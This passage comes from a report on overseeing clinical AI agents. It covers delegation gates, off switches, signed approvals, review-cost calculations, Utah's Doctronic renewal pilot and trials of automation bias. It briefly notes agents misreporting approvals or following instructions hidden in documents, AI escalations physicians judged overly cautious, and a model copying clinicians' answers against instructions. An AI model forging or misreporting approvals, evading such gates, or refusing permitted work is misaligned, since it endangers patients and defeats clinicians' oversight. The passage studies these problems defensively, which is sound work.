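A better arrangement gives the agent its own identity and a separate record of what the clinician has delegated. For example, the record might let the agent draft pain relief orders for one patient until noon, but not sign or send anything. The gate would allow an action only if the clinician could take it, the delegation covers it and the hospital permits the agent to take it. If the agent passes part of the task to a second agent, the second delegation should be no broader and last no longer than the first.

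Revoking the clinician's authority should also stop the agent, but it does so only if the gate checks the clinician's status before each action. If the hospital checks only once, when it issues the agent an eight-hour delegation, C in the earlier calculation rises from 15 minutes to eight hours. The agent could then keep working for up to 33 hours after the clinician left.

The hospital may also need to stop an agent while the clinician keeps working, for example if the agent starts drafting strange doses. Oswal and Cadeddu's system checks an off switch every time an agent asks to act, so it can block the agent at its next action instead of waiting for its credential to expire. The check delays every request, and a failure in the system blocks agents that are working properly. Oswal and Cadeddu have run the system in private pilots but have not published measured results. An off switch can't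 recall a prescription the agent has already sent, so someone would have to contact the pharmacy.

An agent may also report that a doctor has approved something, but the gate can't treat that report as evidence of approval. The message "Dr Lee approved 10 mg" would look the same whether Dr Lee approved that dose, Dr Lee approved an earlier draft for 5 mg, the model misread a note, or the model followed an instruction that someone had hidden in a document.

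The gate needs an approval directly from the doctor. The doctor would give it on a screen the agent can't operate, and the software would sign it with a key the agent can't use. The approval should cover the patient, drug, dose and time, and include a digest of the exact draft. If the agent later changes 5 mg to 10 mg, the digests no longer match and the gate blocks the order. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) extends this idea to signed statements from several independent sources.

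Oswal and Cadeddu take the agent's identity from the secure connection and ignore any name the agent puts in its message, because otherwise an agent could choose whose authority to use.

### Orders left behind by a departed signer

A doctor who loses authority usually leaves some work unfinished. An unsigned draft is the simplest case because it has no legal effect yet. The hospital should block it and ask another prescriber to review the patient. Software shouldn't just replace the name on the draft, because the new prescriber would then be signing a decision that nobody with authority had made. The gate should also repeat its other checks, which for the morphine draft could catch this morning's kidney result if the earlier checks missed it.

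Rules differ from place to place on prescriptions that a doctor signed while still authorised. In *Prescriptions and refills written by a prescriber whose practice has been cancelled* (2025), the Alberta College of Pharmacy tells pharmacists not to fill anything that a prescriber issued after losing the right to prescribe. Earlier prescriptions remain valid, but pharmacists must review them with particular care. Mississippi is stricter, and many of its suspension notices declare all remaining prescriptions and refills invalid. Its Board of Pharmacy also cites a rule that a prescription becomes invalid 30 days after the prescriber-patient relationship ends. The North Dakota Board of Pharmacy leaves prescriptions from doctors who have died, moved or retired to the pharmacist's judgement, and suggests calling the clinic to find out who has taken over the patient's care.

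Mississippi's approach protects patients from a doctor who was prescribing dangerously, but it can leave someone without a drug that is unsafe to stop suddenly. Alberta's approach avoids that if the pharmacist has the time and information for a proper review. The reason the doctor lost authority matters a lot. A retired doctor's blood-pressure prescriptions are probably fine for a few weeks, but a doctor suspended for reckless opioid prescribing may have left many patients on unsafe doses. Where the law allows a choice, a hospital could use the reason to decide which patients to review first.

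Inside the hospital, some orders keep producing new actions after the signer has gone.

| Order | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|
| Repeating order, such as a drug every six hours | Assign another clinician at once, who reviews it before the next dose if possible |
| Standing order, which lets staff or software treat any patient who meets set conditions | Suspend it for new patients until another authorised clinician adopts it |
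| Action that an agent has scheduled for later | Check the signer's authority again when the action is due |

Abruptly cancelling a repeating order could cause harm if, for example, the drug prevents seizures. The hospital should continue urgent treatment while it finds a new clinician, and record who made that decision.

Scheduled actions are easy to overlook because the software may have checked the signer's authority when it created them. If an agent schedules a refill on Monday for the following Friday and the doctor leaves on Wednesday, Monday's check is out of date. The software has to check again before sending the refill, and pass the request to the patient's new doctor if the old one can no longer prescribe.

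## Deciding when an independent human must confirm

If another doctor takes over the morphine patient and has full authority to sign, the hospital still has to decide whether that signature is enough or whether a second person, such as a pharmacist, must confirm the dose first. Independent confirmation means that a qualified person examines the case and makes their own judgement instead of simply adopting the AI's answer. Staff don't have time to do this for every order, so hospitals and regulators choose triggers, which are conditions under which a human must confirm the recommendation.

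### Triggers for confirmation

Software can detect most of the usual triggers by rule, but each leaves something for a person to judge.

| Trigger | What a rule can detect | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk drug | The drug is on a list, such as opioids or blood thinners | Whether a normally safe drug is dangerous for this patient |
| Irreversible action | The order is for an operation or a single large dose | Whether stopping later would limit the harm |
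| Conflicting sources | Two records give different doses | Which record is right |
| Missing data | The record has no kidney result from today | Whether it lacks something that nobody thought to require |
| Patient unlike those in the validation tests | The patient is too young, or pregnant | Whether an unusual mix of illnesses matters |
| Low model confidence | The score is below a threshold | Where to set the threshold |
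| Failed automatic check | The guideline is not the current version | Whether the difference affects this patient |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposes triggers for physician review of three anti-clotting drugs in the Doctronic pilot. Before each refill, the software would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, symptoms of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers such as aspirin, and recent or planned procedures. If the patient answered "yes" to any of these, the request would go to a physician. The patient would also need current laboratory results on file and a physician visit after about 90 days. Software can apply these rules exactly, but the patient has to decide whether a bruise is unusual.

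Patients and pharmacists can also trigger a human review, and they may notice problems that no rule covers. Utah lets patients ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send back a renewal that worries them.

Some failed checks should block the order instead of sending it for confirmation, because confirmation can otherwise become a way to click past the failure. If the signer has lost the right to prescribe, a pharmacist's agreement about the dose doesn't restore it. If the hospital's guideline is out of date, someone should replace it and ask for a new draft.

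Triggers that each apply to few drafts can together send many drafts to a human. If seven triggers each apply to 5% of drafts, independently of each other, about 30% of drafts will meet at least one. A hospital therefore needs a way to decide which triggers are worth the reviewers' time.

### When review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong and L the average harm if it is. Without review, the expected harm is p·L. A reviewer who catches a share s of the errors reduces this to (1 − s)·p·L, but the review costs c. Review is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than its cost:

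s·p·L > c.

L and c have to be in the same unit. The invented numbers below use dollars, which is uncomfortable when the harm may be a death, but any common unit would work. Measured values of s vary a lot between tasks, so the 60% is only an assumption.

| | Blood-pressure renewal | Morphine after surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the draft is wrong (p) | 1% | 2% |
| Average harm if it is wrong (L) | $200 | $500,000 |
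| Share of errors the reviewer catches (s) | 60% | 60% |
| Cost of review, including delay (c) | $10 | $50 |
| Harm prevented per review (s·p·L) | $1.20 | $6,000 |
| Worth reviewing? | No | Yes |

If a share p of drafts are wrong and the reviewer catches a share s of those errors, then (1 − s)·p of all drafts are still wrong after review. Of 1,000 morphine drafts, 20 would be wrong and the reviewer would catch 12, so eight patients would still get a wrong prescription. A second reviewer would catch about five of those eight if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. But if the screen doesn't show the date of the kidney test, both reviewers will probably miss the same error. Lowering p is often better than adding a reviewer. If repeating the search for kidney results halved p, only four errors would remain with a single reviewer.

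The cost c includes the reviewer's time, the chance that the reviewer rejects a good draft, and the chance that the patient runs out of medicine while waiting. Utah's memorandum cites an estimate that links failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 US deaths a year. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, attributes about 30% of this problem to obstacles to getting prescriptions, including their price, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Neither figure is an estimate of how many deaths faster renewals would prevent.

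In an emergency, waiting for a human to confirm a recommendation can do more harm than acting on a wrong one. If a patient has stopped breathing after an opioid overdose, a nurse should give naloxone at once and leave any review until afterwards.

### Using the model's confidence

A hospital can estimate p for each draft from the model's stated confidence. If the model is 97% confident that its draft is right, p is 3%. Under the rule, review is worthwhile when p is greater than c/(s·L). For the blood-pressure renewal, this threshold is 8.3%, so a human should review drafts with less than about 92% confidence. For morphine, the threshold is about one in 6,000, so a draft could skip review only if the model's confidence were above 99.98%, a figure no hospital could easily verify. A list of high-risk drugs is a practical shortcut, because when L is very large, review is worthwhile at almost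 any believable p.

The stated confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 97% of the drafts with 97% confidence are right. Suppose a wrong renewal of a diabetes drug causes $1,000 of harm on average, and s and c are the same as for the blood-pressure renewal. If the model gives a draft 99% confidence and is calibrated, review would prevent an average of only $6 of harm, less than its $10 cost. But if 6% of the drafts with that score are wrong, review would prevent an average of $36 of harm and should not be skipped.

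To check calibration, clinicians can review a sample of past drafts for errors, and the hospital can compare the error rate at each confidence level with the rate the model predicted. The hospital should repeat this after every model change and for important groups of patients, since a model can be well calibrated overall but too confident about, for example, people with kidney disease.

Even a well-calibrated confidence score can't account for facts the model never received. A model given yesterday's normal kidney result could assign high confidence to a morphine dose that might be right for a patient with normal kidneys, even if this patient's kidney function has since declined. Requiring human confirmation when confidence is low therefore can't replace requiring it when data are missing or outdated.

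Selective deferral means letting the AI decide some cases and passing the rest to clinicians. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. Their system used past cases to learn which AI confidence scores marked cases where clinicians had been more accurate than the AI, and it deferred new cases with those scores. On archived British breast-screening data, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual process of two readers and an arbiter, missed no more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

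These results are promising, but the clinicians in the archived data had read an ordinary mix of scans. They might perform differently if they saw only the cases the AI found hard. Cancer screening also usually produces a definite answer eventually, through a biopsy or later scans. For most prescription renewals, nobody finds out whether the decision was right, so a hospital would have much less to learn from.

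### Utah's Doctronic pilot

Doctronic's pilot in Utah is the main real-world example of a plan to remove human review in stages. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's October 2025 agreement, the state's licensing division promised not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice when the software renews a prescription within the agreed terms. The division gave similar protection to clinicians named on renewals who never deal with the patient. The agreement also waives the duty to create a medical record and make it available to the patient, but it leaves patients' legal remedies in place.

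The original list had 192 medicines, including contraceptives and drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, asthma and depression. The state later removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache pills. According to the memorandum, the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But Nonalgorithmic points out that the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug, both of which need blood tests for safe use. The memorandum itself calls for laboratory results before the software renews blood thinners.

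After the 250 renewals that physicians review in advance and the 1,000 that they review afterwards, they check only a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. The state originally counted the 250 across all medicines. It now counts them separately for each group of medicines and has to approve each group's move out of the first phase. (Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires physicians to review every renewal in it.)

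The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing score, whereas the acne pilot requires at least 95% agreement. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to publish the results that led to each change of phase, and to compare how often reviewers disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with each other. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether a 9% disagreement rate reflects a poor system or ordinary differences of opinion between doctors.

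Fierce Healthcare reported results for the first five months, which Doctronic's own physicians produced. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When that physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because only renewals that the first physician questioned got a second review, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also send some approved renewals to a second physician. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed any facts that it missed.

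The AI declined to recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases. Physicians considered 31% of its clinical escalations overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might well improve access, but the earlier results might not apply to the new configuration.

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project later obtained the company's reports to the state, and KUER, a public radio station, published the figures on October 22, 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of these figures, the AI completed about a quarter of requests (fewer than 600 of 2,317), compared with 72% in the earlier results. The two rates probably measure different things, since many requests may have ended at the identity or prescription checks, before any clinical assessment.

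If all 13 renewals that both reviewing physicians disputed on safety grounds were among the requests the AI completed, the rate of such disputes was above 2%. Doctronic says it has had no adverse events and 97% agreement with doctors, and the state has asked 10 volunteer clinicians to review the company's figures. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents. In the analyses Doctronic gave the state, disagreements between its system and physicians carried a minor-to-moderate risk at most. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

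The count of 600 also helps explain why the physicians' review has lasted so long. The medicines list has nine drug classes. If the state counts renewals by these classes, Doctronic needs 250 in each, or 2,250 in total, to complete the first phase for every class. Even if the AI had completed 600 renewals, no more than two classes could have reached 250.

### What 250 good results can prove

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals in one group and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^250. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean run 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound on p:

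(1 − p)^250 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/250 = 1.2%.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound for n cases without an error is about 3/n. The true rate may be much lower than 1.2%, but 250 cases are too few to show that. A 1.2% rate would mean 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. A system that makes a serious error once in every 1,000 renewals would have a 78% chance of making none in 250.

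Another 1,000 clean cases would lower the bound to 0.24%. But physicians review those renewals after they reach the pharmacy, so patients are already exposed to any errors. If the reviewers find one serious error among the first 250, the bound rises to about 1.9%. At the 2% rate suggested by the 13 disputed renewals, 250 cases would contain about five such disagreements, though not all of them would necessarily be serious errors.

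The calculation also assumes that future patients resemble the first 250, that the software stays the same, and that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 60% of errors, finding none in 250 renewals shows only that the true error rate is probably below 2%. The memorandum acknowledges that the people who choose to use Doctronic may not be typical patients. The mix of drugs within a group also matters. The cardiovascular class includes both amlodipine, a common blood-pressure pill, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug. If renewals are counted by group, 250 good amlodipine renewals could end advance review for sacubitril-valsartan, even if the software had hardly handled it.

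### Whether to remove review afterwards

The strongest case for removing human review comes from how prescription renewals usually work. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that a covering clinician often approves a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of some medicines without the prescriber's approval, based on the pharmacy's own records. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so requiring a doctor's review may leave some of them without treatment. If reviewers almost never change the AI's decision, each review prevents very little harm and still takes time. The state can also cancel the agreement for its AI renewal pilot at any time, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published by *JAMA Health Forum*, calls the pilot "a measured step into autonomous medicine".

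Many physicians object to Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend it. The state declined, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That addresses the concern about the first phase but not about later phases. The American College of Physicians objects to renewals without a physician's review at the time of the decision, because a refill request can be a chance to discover that a patient's condition has worsened. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook".

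The state's memorandum concedes that the comparison with pharmacists and busy clinics has a weakness, because a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and may remember them, and an emergency doctor can examine them. It also says that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's software handles. If a physician sees the same incomplete information as the AI, their agreement is weak evidence that a renewal is safe.

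The state says its agreements are written so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases. But patients pay $4 per renewal, and each escalation uses a physician's time, so Doctronic would presumably save money if its software escalated less often.

The cost rule suggests that the number of good results needed should depend on the drug. While physicians review every case, the share of cases in which they catch an error is s·p, the same quantity that appears in the rule. After n cases without a caught error, its upper bound is about 3/n. Removing review is then reasonable if (3/n)·L is no more than c, or

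n ≥ 3L/c.

Errors that reviewers miss don't affect this result, because they would reach patients with or without review. The table uses the earlier invented costs and adds a blood thinner.

| Order | Harm if wrong (L) | Cost of review (c) | Cases needed without a caught error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-pressure renewal | $200 | $10 | 60 |
| Blood-thinner renewal | $50,000 | $10 | 15,000 |
| Morphine after surgery | $500,000 | $50 | 30,000 |

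On these numbers, 250 cases are more than enough for the blood-pressure drug but far too few for the blood thinner. The exact figures depend on guesses about harm, but they differ so much between drugs that better guesses probably wouldn't change the order. A single threshold for every group is easy to administer, but it requires more cases than necessary for the safest drugs and too few for the most dangerous ones. The state's proposal for regular physician visits for patients on blood thinners partly addresses this problem.

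The monthly sample offers limited protection once review ends. Suppose the software handles 1,000 renewals a month in one group, and an update raises the rate of serious errors to 1%. A 5% sample of 50 renewals would have only a 39% chance of including any of the ten errors. Even then, reviewers might miss it, particularly if the harm appears later and the patient goes to a hospital that doesn't report back to Doctronic. Sampling blood thinners more heavily than skin creams would make better use of the same physicians' time.

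Utah will face this decision again soon. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state approved three more pilots in October whose software could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. When a pilot starts a patient on a new drug, there is no earlier prescription to show that the drug suits them, so p is probably higher than for a renewal and more cases are probably worth reviewing.

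## How reliably clinicians catch wrong AI advice

Having a second person review the morphine prescription only helps if that person would notice a wrong dose. The cost calculation was based on the assumption that reviewers catch 60% of errors. In experiments where clinicians were given wrong AI advice, they made the correct decision from about a fifth to more than four-fifths of the time, depending on the task, how obvious the error was and how experienced they were.

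Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to do something because the software didn't prompt it. For example, a doctor might sign for the wrong dose of morphine because the draft recommends 10 mg, or not look for a newer kidney test because the software gave no warning. Most trials measure errors of commission, probably because it is easier to plant a wrong recommendation than to set up a missing one.

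### Trials with wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes, with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the model's ordinary advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Graders who didn't know which advice each physician had received scored their reasoning. Physicians given ordinary advice averaged 84.9%, and those given the advice with errors averaged 73.3%, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The adjusted gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

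That average understates the effect of wrong advice, because half of the second group's cases came with correct advice. If the whole gap came from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Physicians could also ignore the AI, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% in each group consulted it. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

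Radiologists did much worse in an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real product would probably make fewer mistakes, which might lead radiologists to trust it even more.

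Intensive-care physicians caught most of the dangerous advice in a more realistic setting. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient with sepsis, the physicians stated the doses of fluid and blood-pressure drug they would give before seeing the AI's recommendation. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (confidence interval 75% to 91%). The 92% reported in the paper's abstract also includes cases where physicians asked for a senior opinion.

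The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 83% is probably close to a best case, because the unsafe doses were extreme and nobody was under time pressure. If 20 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians would, at these rates, stop about 17 unsafe recommendations and 284 safe ones.

Poor AI advice doesn't always lead to poor decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 US critical care physicians on six difficult cases in which the AI's advice was often poor. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following the AI. Physicians who saw a less prescriptive form of advice chose it in 42.9%. The researchers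 think a definite recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment.

When the AI is rarely wrong, clinicians adopt few of its errors in total. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists read cases with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and adopting an AI error harmed the diagnosis in 12 readings. In the first half of the trial, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 2.5 times as high with the AI as without it.

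Fewer trials look at omission, where people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this happens in aviation and monitoring tasks. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI model that withholds its prediction when it is unsure. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, where clinicians miss a condition the patient has. Some clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as reassurance. If an AI system can't assess the morphine patient's kidney risk, the screen should show that instead of a blank.

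### Trials in which AI support helped

Access to a good model doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with a language model had a median score of 76% and those without it had 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused those cases in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the clinician's. The trial's 70 US physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI gave its opinion first (9.9 points higher, confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and 82% when it gave a second opinion (6.8 points higher, 4.0 to 9.6). After physicians saw the second opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases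 but fell in 12.

In a Spanish trial, 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant that displayed possible diagnoses (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*). The doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). When the AI was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of consultations if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% if they couldn't. This second difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 2.08, confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

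The largest real-world studies come from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its AI Consult software checks the record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal; red requires review. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covered 39,849 visits. *Kenya's AI Consult reduces errors in 20000 clinical encounters* (Shroff, 2025) reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* lists OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, as a funder.

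A later randomised trial at the same clinics found better decisions but no clear benefit to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Experts were more likely to rate diagnoses (odds ratio 1.74, confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and treatment plans (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34) as appropriate when the officer had the AI. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, which favours the AI, but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

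Many clinicians in this trial disregarded good advice, the opposite mistake to automation bias. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts and rated about 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28.4%.

An AI tool can raise clinicians' average accuracy and still endanger the patients for whom it is wrong. Suppose clinicians are right 75% of the time alone, 90% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. They gain 15 points when the AI is right and lose 25 when it is wrong, so their average improves if the AI is wrong in fewer than 37.5% of cases. A hospital that looked only at the average could approve a tool that gave wrong advice for one patient in five.

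### What makes a second check independent

An independent reviewer needs separate access to the source data. A pharmacist who sees only the draft and the words "kidney function normal" can confirm that 10 mg suits a patient with normal kidneys, but can't check whether this patient's kidneys are normal. The reviewer also has to use the data. Festor and colleagues tracked the gaze of 19 physicians and found that they looked more at the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, but didn't look more at the patient's chart or monitor.

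The reviewer should also record a dose before seeing the AI's answer. Otherwise the hospital can't tell whether the reviewer reached the same dose independently or simply accepted the AI's. The software can also compare the recorded dose with the draft.

Reviewers also need enough time. In the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure made pathologists' answers follow the AI's errors more closely. It didn't make automation bias more frequent, although the study may have been too small to detect an increase.

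Reviewers need the power to reject recommendations. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital whose software flagged questionable prescriptions at different levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. The levels covered different kinds of problems, so the power to block probably explains only part of the difference.

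Even a reviewer who meets all these conditions can make the same mistake as the AI. In the Spanish trial, doctors who never saw the AI's wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time, presumably because the same symptoms misled both. In difficult cases, agreement between a human and an AI system is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than it seems.

### Evidence from medication double checks

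Hospitals have relied on second checks for decades, especially when nurses give high-risk drugs. In a 2021 study that IVTeam summarises, Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, but only 36 of those checks (1.0%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Required double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Double checks took 6.4 minutes on average.

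When nurses double-checked a dose that didn't require it, errors were less likely (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). They may have picked the doses they had doubts about and checked them more carefully. A doctor who opens a draft that already shows the AI's dose is in much the same position as a second nurse who is influenced by the first.

Other evidence is mixed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) reviewed 13 studies, three of them of good quality. Of those three, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. In a simulation trial summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), pairs of nurses found more errors than nurses working alone but still missed many.

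Two people can also check something together and miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that a double check could still have stopped, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the step that contained the error but did not notice it.

Researchers writing in Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* blame ineffective double checks on "social loafing", the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. They cite a hospital evaluation that followed 4,417 children for 40 months after mandatory double checks for high-risk drugs ended and found no increase in errors or deaths. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, put more weight on working conditions, such as interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. They add that junior nurses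 may hesitate to question a senior colleague.

These results are a reason to use fewer double checks and make them properly independent. Few of the checks in Westbrook and colleagues' study were independent, so its null result is weak evidence about how well independent checks work.

### What alert override rates show

Clinicians override most drug-interaction alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites rates of 49% to 96% across health systems. An override rate alone can't show that clinicians ignore warnings, though people often treat it as proof. Suppose software raises 100 alerts, of which 10 are important, and a doctor overrides 90. The same 90% override rate could mean that the doctor accepted the 10 important alerts and made every decision correctly, or accepted 10 unimportant ones and missed every important warning.

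Many overrides are correct because many alerts are poor. The same review describes a medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. Some alerts are faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives the example of a hospital admission alert that also appeared when outpatient staff opened a patient's record.

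The reasons for an override are more informative than the rate. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied a blood-pressure alert for patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 59.6% of the time, most often saying they would repeat the measurement, which is sensible if they did. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 4% of these alerts in emergency care, 57% in rheumatology, and 60% for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, some of whom had presumably tolerated it well.

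Frequent false alarms are dangerous because clinicians can get into the habit of overriding alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that this habit can cause them to miss a true alert. To find out how often this happens, a hospital has to review a sample of overridden alerts and count how many of those alerts were correct.

### Comparing review designs

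Having clinicians judge a case before they see the AI's advice is the obvious way to protect their independence, but trials conflict on whether it improves accuracy. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between the two orders, though physicians who saw the AI first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was usually right in these cases, so relying on it helped. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which physicians were more accurate when they judged first, and another in which veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI first. The radiologists who judged first rarely changed their minds. Average scores don't establish which order works better when the AI is wrong, which is the important question for a safety check.

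The AI can also copy the clinician. In a sample of Everett and colleagues' cases, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had received them first, compared with 3% when it hadn't. The researchers had told the model to disregard the clinician's answer. The software should therefore withhold the clinician's answer from the AI and compare the two answers afterwards.

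Highlighting disagreements between a clinician and an AI directs attention to cases where at least one of them must be wrong. Kim and colleagues tested this with 50 pharmacists who checked whether pills matched a prescription. In one version, the AI's answer appeared only if it contradicted the pharmacist's. When it contradicted a correct decision, pharmacists' trust in the AI fell further than when they saw its answer from the start. The researchers had deliberately chosen images on which the AI was only 79% accurate, so a more accurate system would contradict fewer correct decisions. Showing only disagreements can't catch an error that the pharmacist and the AI share.

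Another option is to show how far other models agree with the advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The 72 physicians, all trained in AI, received wrong advice in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is encouraging, but the traffic light, like a confidence score, can't account for facts the models never received.

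Asking clinicians for reasons produces a useful record, as it did with the blood-pressure alert. It is less clear whether this helps them catch errors, since they may start picking reasons from a list automatically. Requiring reviewers to name the kidney result they relied on, with its date, would at least make them look at it.

A hospital can measure vigilance by inserting known errors. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which staff prepared an opioid in a room with planted mistakes. Only 55% noticed a documented allergy, and 60% noticed that the name on the wristband didn't match the record. The typical participant completed one of the seven items in the double check.

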